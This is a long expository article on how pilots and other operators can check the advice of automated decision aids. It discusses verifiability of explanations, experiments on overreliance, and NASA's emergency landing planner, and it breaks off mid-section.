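# Can Operators Check the Reasoning of Automated Decision Aids in Aviation and Other Safety-Critical Work?

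## Decision aids, operators and what checking means

A decision aid is a system that gives a person information, a ranking of options or a recommended action, and leaves the decision to that person. Pilots, air traffic controllers, clinicians and nuclear control room staff all use such aids. The operator is the person who must act on the advice or reject it while the work is under way. Since the 1980s, engineers and psychologists have studied how well operators and aids perform together, especially how well operators tell good advice from bad.

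An airliner is flying from Sharm El Sheikh in Egypt to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, the crew learns that a power cut has closed Hamburg airport for at least the next few hours. A tablet next to the pilot lists the airports within reach, with the runway, the weather and the fuel that would remain at each, and marks Hanover as the best choice. The pilot has some minutes to accept Hanover or pick another airport. The tablet's ranking takes no account of traffic, but every other aircraft bound for Hamburg also needs a runway, and Hanover is running out of room. The recommendation still looks sensible because Hanover is Hamburg's usual alternate and has good ground connections to Hamburg, and the weather at Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig is slightly worse.

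In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) based this case on a pilot's own experience and presented it to 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator, some with a recommendation on the tablet and some without. In another, far more urgent scenario, a passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland, and the aid recommends Casablanca, which is about ten minutes closer than Faro in Portugal. According to the follow-up, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), the pilot's main difficulty in both cases is gathering and combining the relevant information from several sources.

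The engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, reproduced by Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, shows the boundary of the term "decision aid" most clearly. At the lower levels, the computer offers one or more alternatives. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. From the sixth upwards, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time, or acts first and reports afterwards, and the decision no longer rests with the operator in the same way.

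### Four outcomes of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it, which makes four outcomes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four in an experiment where 240 lay people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right three times in four. These are the shares of all decisions among the 60 participants who saw only the model's overall verdict:

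| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance, 50.8% | Mistaken rejection, 24.2% |
| Advice is wrong | Mistaken acceptance, 14.1% | Correct rejection, 10.9% |

Used-car prices are no guide to cockpits, but the arithmetic carries over. These participants had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, since they rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right. Even so, only 31% of their rejections were correct, because right advice was three times as common. If an aid is right with probability *a*, and the operator rejects wrong advice at rate *w* and right advice at rate *r*, the share of rejections that are correct is

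(1 − *a*)*w* / [(1 − *a*)*w* + *ar*].

If the aid's accuracy rises from 75% to 95% and the operator's two rates stay the same, the share of refusals that are correct falls from 31% to about 7%. An operator whose refusals mostly turn out to be mistaken may therefore be no worse at judging advice than before, because the change can come entirely from improvement in the aid.

Researchers still use the names Parasuraman and Riley gave the two failures in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglect or underuse of it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

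Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) measured misuse and disuse in *A Framework of Automation Use*. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three quarters of a second, and saw an aid's answer before giving their own. The researchers measured misuse as the students' error rate when the aid was wrong (0.27) and disuse as their error rate when it was right (0.13). One weakness of this measure is that a student who would have missed the soldier anyway still counts as having misused the aid. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a stricter scheme, in which people record a judgement before receiving advice, and overreliance means giving up a correct first judgement for wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) criticises simple agreement rates on similar grounds, because they do not show whether users were right before the advice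 or how it influenced them.

All these schemes need an independent standard of right and wrong, and diversions often lack one. Before the study, Zhang and colleagues asked four pilots what they would do about the heart attack. The four preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife, so the researchers treated advice to divert to Casablanca as advice that pilots would dislike. In the simulator, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca.

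### What an operator can check

An operator needs some evidence about each piece of an aid's advice to do better than always accepting it or always refusing it. This evidence can come from the aid's inputs, the steps of its computation, the answer itself or the aid's past record.

Checking the inputs means establishing that the aid's data are accurate and that they cover what matters. A pilot who compared the tablet's figures for Hanover with the weather reports and fuel gauges would find no errors, and nothing in the table would alert the pilot that traffic was missing. Coverage was also the pilots' main question. Seventeen of the 32 wondered exactly what the system considered, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach or whether the fuel figure included final reserves. Only three wondered why it gave a certain recommendation, and four wondered how it weighted its criteria.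 The researchers had told all the pilots that the aid ignored whatever was not in the table, but a pilot can know that and still not think of traffic.

Tracing means following the steps from inputs to advice. This aid gives each airport a subscore on every criterion and adds up the weighted subscores. A pilot with the weights, a calculator and enough time could repeat the sum, find no mistake and still divert to a full airport. The advice can also be right when a step is wrong. With the wrong weight for runway length, Casablanca might still rank first for the heart attack and be the right place to land. The steps were sound but an input was wrong when an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. Dzindolet and colleagues recount that the crew typed part of a radio beacon's code and took the first entry on the computer's list, which was a beacon at Bogotá,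 well behind the aircraft. The flight computer turned the aircraft towards Bogotá, and it hit a mountain.

A pilot can also test the answer directly, without checking the data or the sum. One radio call to air traffic control establishes whether Hanover can take another aircraft, and the pilot needs no knowledge of weights to understand the reply. Strictly speaking, only this check verifies the advice; the others give indirect evidence about it. But it covers only what the operator thinks to ask, and it more easily shows that an option is acceptable than that it is the best one. The controller can confirm that Hanover has room, but finding out whether Berlin would be better takes longer. Under the time pressure of the heart attack, many pilots used a lighter version of this check. They took the first airport on the list and looked for anything against it, or scanned the flying times to confirm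 that it was the closest.

The aid's past record is the easiest thing for an operator to consult, since the operator already remembers it. Zhang and colleagues opened each session with an engine failure after take-off from Geneva, for which the aid sensibly recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, to build the pilots' trust. Thirty of the 32 pilots chose Charles de Gaulle. Hanover came two scenarios later. A good record is evidence about the next recommendation to the extent that the next case resembles the earlier ones, and the closure of an entire airport resembles few of them. Mosier (2009) adds in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that errors of intuition follow a normal distribution, whereas step-by-step analysis is usually accurate and occasionally very wrong. The research behind this concerns human judgement, but if computed advice behaves the same way, operators can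 infer little about the size of the next error from a long run of good recommendations. Likewise, a past failure does not mean that the next recommendation will be wrong.

Engineers use "verification" to mean establishing, before an aid enters service, that it meets its specification across many situations. They have test cases and access to the code. An operator, by contrast, checks the aid in one situation, with little time and usually without seeing the code, but knows what has happened that day. Even if engineers had verified every line of the diversion aid's code, it would still have ranked Hanover first, because its specification did not mention traffic.

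Qantas Flight 32 shows the same gap in real operations. In November 2010, one of the Airbus A380's engines failed violently after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. As Mosier and colleagues describe it, the crew worked through a large number of alerts from the aircraft's monitoring system, which repeatedly directed them to the same actions while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The pilots eventually set the list of actions aside, worked out what was still usable and planned a successful landing. The monitoring system was highly capable, but it could not adapt the listed actions to the situation as a whole.

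### How experts judge a situation

The Qantas crew stopped processing items and formed a picture of the aircraft. The best-known psychological account of this kind of judgement comes from firefighting. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have done more than one thing. They found any sign that the officer had compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of these cases. In more than 80%, the officer had recognised the situation as typical and responded in the usual way. About 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

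From these interviews, Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model. The officer matches the scene to a familiar type by its goals, visible cues and likely causes. The type comes with expectations about what will happen next and a queue of actions, starting with the most typical. If the match is good, the officer acts. If something looks odd, the officer imagines carrying out the action, then adopts it, alters it or moves on to the next. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) stresses that this mental simulation is quick, not an exhaustive weighing of pros and cons. Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* says the model's most critical claim is that experience lets people come up with a plausible option first.

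One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who hung from the supports of a road sign under a highway overpass while two firefighters held on to her. The commander imagined using the standard harness, but it fastens from the front. The woman was face down, and turning her would have endangered her and the crew. A second standard device, a strap, had the same drawback. The commander then thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckles easily from behind, and sent for it. This took less than a minute, and the commander never compared two options. The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it, but firefighters on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better.

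Recognizing a familiar type of situation also helps experts check their judgment, because they know what to expect. Another officer led a crew into a burning house and turned a hose on what seemed to be the heart of the fire. The water had too little effect, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. The officer could not explain this but ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed; the real fire was in the basement. The officer attributed the decision to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between the cues and the familiar pattern.

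The evidence is limited because it consists of recollections of decisions made under time pressure, and because the researchers had to infer many of the alternatives themselves, without formally testing whether coders agreed. At an oil pumping station fire that burned for almost a week, officers had more time and often deliberated, usually in groups. Many airlines also teach pilots to compare options, using a routine called FOR-DEC (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pilots compared several airports in depth when Hamburg closed, but tended to consider only the first when a passenger's life was at stake. Recognition is thus less a fixed trait of experts than a method operators turn to as time runs out.

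The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness divides such a judgement into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting how they will develop. The pilot on the way to Hamburg perceives the closure message and the fuel state, understands that all inbound traffic has lost its destination, and projects that Hanover will be full on arrival. The aid's ranking leaves out this last step. Mosier and colleagues group such work under the "front end" of a decision, where the crew diagnoses the problem and assesses risk and time. The "back end" is the choice of a response. An aid that recommends an airport supplies the back end and leaves the pilot to do the front end alone.

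Mosier's earlier paper uses the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's distinction between two ways a judgement can be good. A judgement has correspondence if it fits the world, and coherence if its parts are consistent with one another. A pilot who estimates the distance to a runway by looking out of the window is using a correspondence strategy, which relies on individually fallible cues. A pilot who checks that the flight mode, engine readings and navigation display agree with each other and with the phase of flight is using a coherence strategy. Experienced pilots can often judge the view outside by intuition, but they need to analyse displays, since the same digits can mean different things in different modes. In the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, the crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. In the active mode, the setting "–33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet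 per minute, and the cockpit looked much the same in either mode.

Mosier argues that coherence is the main route to correspondence in a modern cockpit, because pilots often cannot see the world that their instruments describe. But designers who simplify displays often bury the data a pilot would need to retrace a system's actions. A coherent picture can also be false, as in Mosier's example of a landing where every system agrees but a truck is stalled on the runway. Hanover is a similar case, because all the entries in the table agree and only a fact from outside the table reveals the problem.

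### How aids compute

Aids reach their advice in other ways. Five methods cover most of them:

- Rules: the aid compares the facts with stored conditions and issues the output that belongs to whichever condition holds, as a thermostat switches on the heating below a set temperature.
- Weighted scores: the aid rates each option on several criteria, multiplies the ratings by weights and adds them up, as a consumer magazine does when it ranks washing machines.
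- Cost minimisation: the aid attaches a cost to every possible result and picks the action with the lowest expected total, as a person does who carries an umbrella because a soaking would be worse than the extra weight.
- Search: the aid tries out many possible sequences of steps and keeps the best one it finds, as a satellite navigation system does with routes.
- Learned policies: a training process adjusts the aid's internal numbers over many examples or trials until situations lead directly to suitable actions, as with a spam filter that has learned from messages that users marked as junk.

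Real systems mix these methods. NASA's diversion planner searches for routes and also ranks them by a calculated score. Klein and colleagues contrasted human experts with the textbook procedure, which compares all the options at once against all the criteria. The officers they studied considered one option at a time and stopped at the first that would work. Similarly, a chess grandmaster explores a favourite move in depth, whereas the chess programs of the time examined every move shallowly.

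An aid can reason differently from a pilot at every step and still reach the same answer. Seven of the eight pilots who had neither recommendations nor highlights chose Casablanca for the heart-attack patient, and the weighted sum also ranked it first. The weighted sum failed over Hanover because it had no term for traffic, not because it was a sum, and one of the eight unaided pilots also chose Hanover without considering traffic. To show that advice is wrong, an operator has to find a fault in its inputs, its steps or its answer, and a difference from the pilot's own reasoning is not such a fault. The difference does make checking more work, though. A pilot who thinks "everyone else will go to Hanover too" can say so to a colleague, who will understand at once. The aid has only a list of subscores, none of which corresponds to that thought.

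## Why some recommendations are easier to check than others

Designers often respond to this difficulty by adding an explanation, hoping that operators who see an aid's reasons will catch more of its mistakes. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that most explanations cannot have this effect, because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer, and most explanations instead describe how the aid reached it.

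One standard of success is complementary performance, where the person and the aid together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by comparing the errors of the person, the aid and the pair on the same cases. Measuring it this way requires cases with known answers.

To do better than either the aid or the person alone, the person must accept the advice in some cases and reject it in others, which requires some information about the case at hand. Experience sometimes supplies that information. Photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow without needing an explanation, because they know it tends to err there. An explanation improves the person's decisions only if it helps them tell right advice from wrong.

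Even a poor aid is useful when people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an aid that chooses the right label for an image from 1,000 options only 10% of the time, but whose answers a person can check perfectly. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone accepts the aid's correct answers, labels the remaining images without it, and reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% accuracy. Someone who is right half the time alone reaches only 55%, because they still have to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

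Explanations of how an aid reached its answer usually fail for one of two reasons. The aid can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. For example, it might label a film review favourable and highlight the praise for the special effects, even though the review goes on to call the film terrible. The aid can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject the answer. Highlighting works much better when the highlighted text is enough to verify the answer, as when an aid answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Ulm as his birthplace.

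Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation's faithfulness matters little for checking a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards. The justification misdescribes how they got the answer, but if it is sound, anyone can use it to check the answer. The full list of weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check a decision. They accept that faithful explanations help developers find faults and help users learn over time what an aid is good at. An operator who will use the same aid for years therefore has more reason to care about faithfulness than their argument about a single decision suggests.

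### Certificates and mazes

Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to what computer scientists call a certificate, which is evidence that makes an answer quick to check even when it was slow to find. For example, suppose 100 points have 300 lines between them, and each point must be given one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to colour the points, but checking a finished colouring takes only 300 comparisons, one per line, and the check works even if the colouring came from an unreliable source.

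Following a path through a maze likewise takes far less effort than finding one. If the path runs through a wall, we know that path is wrong, but we don't know whether there is another way out.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with 731 online participants in five studies. Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated aid suggested an exit and was right in 80% of the mazes. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the aid's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

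In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted path reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in mazes of 50 × 50 squares. It made no clear difference in 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 mazes, although the researchers had predicted an effect in the 25 × 25 mazes too. They interpret the results to mean that people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of agreeing, and that a path saves little effort in a maze they could solve at a glance.

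In the second study, the researchers gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. People overrelied more than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation. The two versions held the same information and were equally faithful, so only the effort of using them differed. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong exit.

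These mazes made checking unusually easy because the researchers gave every wrong suggestion a visible fault. The recommendation of Hanover had no such fault, since all the figures on the tablet were correct. The maze study is good evidence about what people do with a certificate they can read easily, but it doesn't show how often a real aid could supply one.

### Is the argument circular?

Fok and Weld also listed 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier experiments in 25 papers. For each, they recorded whether the explanation allowed checking and whether the human-AI team did better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

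| Explanation allowed checking? | Team beat both? | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without the explanation | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

Two of the three cases in the middle row come from experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. The five successes involved trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, the mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations from a language model. In most of the 21 failures, the explanations ranked the inputs by their influence on the output, for tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

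A match this perfect should raise suspicion. If "allows checking" means "helps people tell right answers from wrong ones", the theory is true by definition, and Fok and Weld concede that it "may appear self-evident". They don't give a rule for deciding which explanations allowed checking, or mention raters who decided without knowing the results. Written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long documents count as uncheckable in one experiment, where the team failed, while interactive rationales for long multiple-choice questions count as checkable in another, where it succeeded. The interaction may well have made the difference, but nobody established that beforehand. The maze entry is also weaker than it looks, because none of the studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues had a group that solved the test mazes alone. They compared people who saw paths with people who saw only suggestions.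 In pilot studies, people without help were right 83.5% of the time.

The theory avoids being circular if researchers measure how easy an answer is to check before they look at how well the team does. The maze study comes closest to this. The researchers varied the size of the maze and the format of the path, registered most of their predictions in advance, and failed to confirm two of them. One was an effect predicted for middle-sized mazes, which would have had to appear if the claim were true by definition.

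In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that separates checkability from the model's accuracy. They sort a language model's answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without seeing the model's justification. They average the raters' accuracy with the justification over the four groups, giving each equal weight. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5 even if the model is right 90% of the time. The score measures how well raters judge answers, so it cannot explain why they judge well or badly, but a designer could measure it with one set of people and use it to predict how well another set will judge.

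### Results since 2024

The best recent support comes from experiments that compare giving people evidence with giving them an argument. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had only an explanation from a language model that the researchers had told to justify the answer. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published averages and is approximate.

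| Help available | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 40% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because the people with explanations also rejected fewer right answers. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text did somewhat better than people with the paragraphs, though the difference was not statistically significant.

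*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found a similar pattern among people who fact-checked sentences written by a language model. On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, showing people its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right, and did not lower it when the fact-checker was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to about 85%, when it was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two candidate answers likewise gained 17.4 percentage points in accuracy where the model was right, and did not gain significantly where it was wrong.

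Jain and colleagues also achieved complementary performance. They let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to people who had the evidence. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, against 87.7% for the AI alone. Dividing the work the same way but giving people no assistance reached 89.3%, so almost half of the gain did not depend on an explanation. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. An explanation that helps a novice check may only repeat what an expert would have found without it.

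In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who were mostly unable to check an answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates university-entrance problems in science and mathematics that were too hard for most of them, along with AI answers that were wrong half the time. The published figures imply that participants rejected about 47% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 42% when they also saw an argument for it, and 53% when they saw arguments for and against. This loosely fits the theory, since an argument against an answer gives people somewhere to look for a fault. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences could be due to chance.

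Broader reviews are consistent with the theory but don't directly test it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments and found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two partners alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Teams did better than either partner when the human was the stronger one, but fell short of the AI when it was stronger. The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI. Teams beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better partner by 0.35. Explanations were associated with larger gains over humans alone, but the researchers report no such link for beating both partners. One would expect this if explanations mainly persuade people to accept advice from an aid that is better than they are. But the comparison is exploratory and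 combines explanations that allow checking with those that don't.

A rival account emphasizes the information an aid has that the person lacks. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that, across four tasks, the amount of new information in the AI's advice predicted how much people improved on their own performance. The two accounts are compatible, because new information makes a gain possible and checking keeps the aid's errors from undoing it. Research since 2024 supports a weaker version of Fok and Weld's claim, that evidence people can check helps more than arguments for the answer, but teams can also gain by dividing the work sensibly.

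### Three kinds of claim

Fok and Weld do not write about cockpits or control rooms, so applying their argument to the claims below is an interpretation that goes beyond their paper.

When a decision aid claims that a route stays clear of traffic, a controller can check the claim by following the route and judging whether each aircraft that comes near it will be far enough from the one flying it. The work grows with the number of aircraft near the route, not with the number of routes the aid considered. If the controller finds a conflict, that rules out only this route. The check is only as reliable as the traffic picture and the forecast of where each aircraft will be.

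A pilot cannot confirm that no safer airport exists by inspecting only the recommended one, however carefully. Finding one safer airport would refute the claim, but confirming it requires checking every airport within reach. Fok and Weld discuss a maze with three exits, where the aid names the exit with the shortest path. They conjecture that showing the path to that exit alone would not help, but showing the shortest paths to all three would. Even then, the person can only confirm that the three paths are valid and compare their lengths. To know whether each is really the shortest path to its exit, the person must trust the aid or do another search. A table of airports has the same gap, because the pilot can compare the rows but cannot tell from them whether a column is missing.

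Operators often do not need the best option. A pilot who asks only whether Hanover is acceptable can check that one airport without comparing it to every other. This takes much less work, but the pilot will sometimes miss a better airport.

If a decision aid tells a radar operator "This contact is probably hostile", the operator can check the contact's speed, its course and whether it answers a radio call, but can't directly check its intention. The decisive evidence may be what the contact does next, and by then it may be too late to respond. Even then, a single outcome can't show whether the probability was right. If the aid gives an 80% probability that a contact is hostile and it turns out to be an airliner, the estimate may still have been sound. Before the aid enters service, testers need to check over a long series of cases whether contacts rated at 80% are hostile about 80% of the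 time. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting crime, arguing that no explanation can make a single prediction fully checkable when the outcome depends partly on chance.

### When a check is worth its cost

Even an easy check takes time and attention. It pays on average if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the advice is wrong, *d* the probability that the check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss that finding it avoids, and *C* the cost of the check. The check must also finish while the operator can still act on the result. This simple version leaves out the harm done when a check leads someone to reject good advice.

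*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) builds a fuller model from similar parts, in which deeper checks take more effort. A first look catches the obvious errors with little effort, while recalculating the answer or calling in an expert takes much more. The condition therefore applies to each further check separately.

The figures in this example are invented. A poor choice of diversion airport costs an airline €20,000 in fuel, buses and crew hours. A radio call exposes half of the poor choices and takes up attention worth €200. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time, the call saves 0.05 × 0.5 × €20,000 = €500 on average, so it is worth making. If the aid improves and is wrong only 1% of the time, the same call saves €100 on average and is no longer worth making. The call breaks even at an error rate of 2%.

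Now suppose the loss is an accident costing €20 million. With the better aid, each call is worth €100,000 on average, 500 times its cost. But the pilot's experience is the same as before. Of every 200 calls, 199 find no error, and a pilot who makes 100 calls has about a 60% chance of never finding one. Because pilots rarely find errors and almost never see the loss that a call prevents, each call seems like a waste of time even when it is worthwhile. People do respond to stakes they can see. When Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

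As aids become more accurate, their remaining errors may also become harder to find. Zhu and colleagues compared seven language models and found that the most accurate tended to score among the lowest on a measure of checkability, mainly because their wrong answers came with more convincing justifications. The raters were also language models, so the result may not hold for people. If it does, *p* and *d* fall together. In the example, halving the chance of finding an error would cut the value of a call from €100 to €50.

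Designers can make checks faster. *HoT* (2025) reports that highlighting the supporting facts in a question and in a model's answer cut the time people took to check the answer by nearly 25%. Shortening the radio call by that much would lower the break-even error rate from 2% to 1.5%. Operators can also check only when the aid is more likely than usual to be wrong. The fact-checker used by Jain and colleagues was right 87.7% of the time overall but only 60.5% of the time on the sentences where it was least confident. The closure of a whole airport is a similar sign that the aid may be wrong, but it helps only if the pilot recognises it.

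The time available can matter more than any of these factors. The crew bound for Hamburg has an hour of flying left and has time for a two-minute call. With a heart-attack patient on board, every minute spent comparing airports may do harm, and that harm should be counted in *C*. A check that takes a minute is useless to an operator who has to act within 30 seconds, however large the loss it could have prevented.

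## Aids that rank options by a calculated score

Between 2009 and 2018, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center published a series of studies of an aid that ranks diversion airports. The aid's main component is the Emergency Landing Planner, which estimates the risk of landing on each runway within reach. The researchers later built this planner into the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which advises a ground operator who looks after several flights at once. NASA was interested in this role because it was exploring whether airliners could fly with one pilot instead of two.

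The original planner was designed for damaged aircraft. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and debris cut the hydraulic lines, which left the crew with no working control surfaces. They steered with the thrust of the other two engines and reached Sioux City, Iowa, where 185 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. Engineers have since developed controllers that help pilots keep a damaged aircraft in the air, but the pilots still have to choose a runway. Their experience helps less than usual because the aircraft may turn well only to one side or have to land much faster than normal.

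### How the planner estimates risk

The planner uses the aircraft's position, speed and altitude, and what the aircraft can still do. It also uses the weather, the runways within range and the emergency services at each airport. Terrain blocks a route completely, while storms, icing, turbulence and built-up areas only add to its risk.

Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues (2009), in *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, measured risk in expected deaths, which let them count people on the ground as well as passengers and crew. For the flight to the airport, let *c* be the probability of keeping control for one nautical mile in clear air, and *k* the severity of any bad weather, from 1 for light to 5 for extreme (0 if there is none). The probability of completing a leg of *n* nautical miles is then

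(*c* × 0.99 × 0.9ᵏ)ⁿ.

The 0.99 allows for the damage getting worse on the way, and so favours nearby airports. Multiplying the results for all the legs, and multiplying again by a further probability for every turn, gives *R*, the probability of reaching the airport under control. The expected deaths are:

| Phase | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Flight to the airport | *B* × (1 − *R*) |
| Approach | (*B* + 0.1*N*) × (1 − *C* × *V* × *F*) |
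| Landing | *B* × (1 − *r*²⁻ᶠ) |

*B* is the number of people on board. *N* is the number of people per square mile under the approach path, and 0.1 is the approximate area, in square miles, over which a crash is assumed to kill people. *C* is 0 if the cloud base is below the height at which the pilot must see the runway or abandon the approach, and rises to 1 when the base is 1,000 feet above that height. *V* rises from 0 at a visibility of half a mile to 1 at three miles, and *F* is the probability of keeping control on the final leg. In the last row, *r* is the probability of a successful landing and *f* rates the emergency services from 0 to 1. With 150 people on board and *r* = 0.8, the formula gives 30 expected deaths if the emergency services are good and 54 if there are none.

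The value of *r* depends on the runway's length and width, the landing speed and the crosswind. An aircraft needs about 40 feet of runway for each knot of touchdown speed, after subtracting the headwind. At 180 knots into a 20-knot headwind, that comes to 6,400 feet. A 4,800-foot runway gets a length factor of 0.75, and every runway longer than 6,400 feet gets a factor of 1.

Meuleau and colleagues wanted only a rough ranking and did not plan to show pilots the numbers, some of which are far too high to be literal predictions of deaths. If the cloud base is 500 feet above the minimum and the visibility is 1.75 miles, *C* and *V* are both 0.5, and the formula predicts at least 112 deaths among 150 people. Airliners land safely in such weather every day. Meuleau and colleagues suspected that their figure for storms was too pessimistic but kept it for the time being because it steered routes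 away from bad weather. They also do not explain how the planner combines the three phases into one ranking, which a pilot would need to know to trace the advice.

The planner links many points in the airspace into a network and searches it for routes using A*, a standard method that repeatedly extends the route with the lowest total risk. That total is the risk already incurred plus an estimate of the risk still to come. A later version, using 1,000 points each linked to its 100 nearest neighbours, produced a ranked list of routes in under six seconds. The search does not always find the best route, and the pilot does not see the routes it discarded.

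A pilot can still make sense of much of the advice from a map. In one test over Arizona, the planner's first choice was a runway at Flagstaff, which the aircraft could reach by flying around a line of thunderstorms. The opposite end of the runway was closer and had better winds, but the route to it went through the storms. When the researchers reduced the aircraft's range, it could no longer make the detour, and the planner ranked the runways at Winslow first. A pilot who saw the storms and the range on a map could follow this reasoning without knowing any of the probabilities.

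### When crews disagreed with the ranking

In *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues (2011) tested the planner with five airline crews in a full-motion simulator. In each run, the crew had the planner, a list of nearby airports grouped by runway length, or a ranking that ignored weather along the route. In a few of the hardest cases, crews with the list took more than 20 minutes to decide, while crews with the planner took four or five. In mild weather the planner gave no measurable advantage, because the best choice was usually a large airport nearby, which crews could easily find without it.

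Several crews chose Colorado Springs because its 13,000-foot runway attracted them. The planner had ranked it low because of one-mile visibility in blowing snow and a strong crosswind. In the planner's formula, extra length does not raise a runway's score once the runway is long enough. Almost every crew that tried to land at Colorado Springs lost control. The top-ranked runway was only 7,000 feet long, but it had good visibility and a strong headwind, and the crews that chose it generally landed safely.

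In this case the score was right and the experts were wrong, but the display did little to help them see this. The cockpit screen had room only for two-letter codes, such as CE for a low cloud ceiling, and did not show how serious each risk was. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) later suggested that the crews might have chosen differently if they had known the level of risk.

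The planner had faults too. Meuleau and colleagues concluded that it underestimated crosswinds for aircraft with rudder damage and gave too little weight to high touchdown speeds. It also did not account for rough terrain near the approach path, which the pilots considered. The researchers describe many of their results as anecdotal because they tested few crews, who grew tired and became familiar with the scenarios. They also did not know how anyone could verify that the planner would give the best recommendation in every case.

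### Tracing the sum and choosing the weights

*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017) describes a later version of the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner that rates fuel, distance and the services at each airport as well as the risk of an accident. The planner combines these ratings into an overall score, with weights that depend on the situation.

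In this invented example, an aid rates two airports from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on runway, weather and distance, then adds up each airport's weighted ratings.

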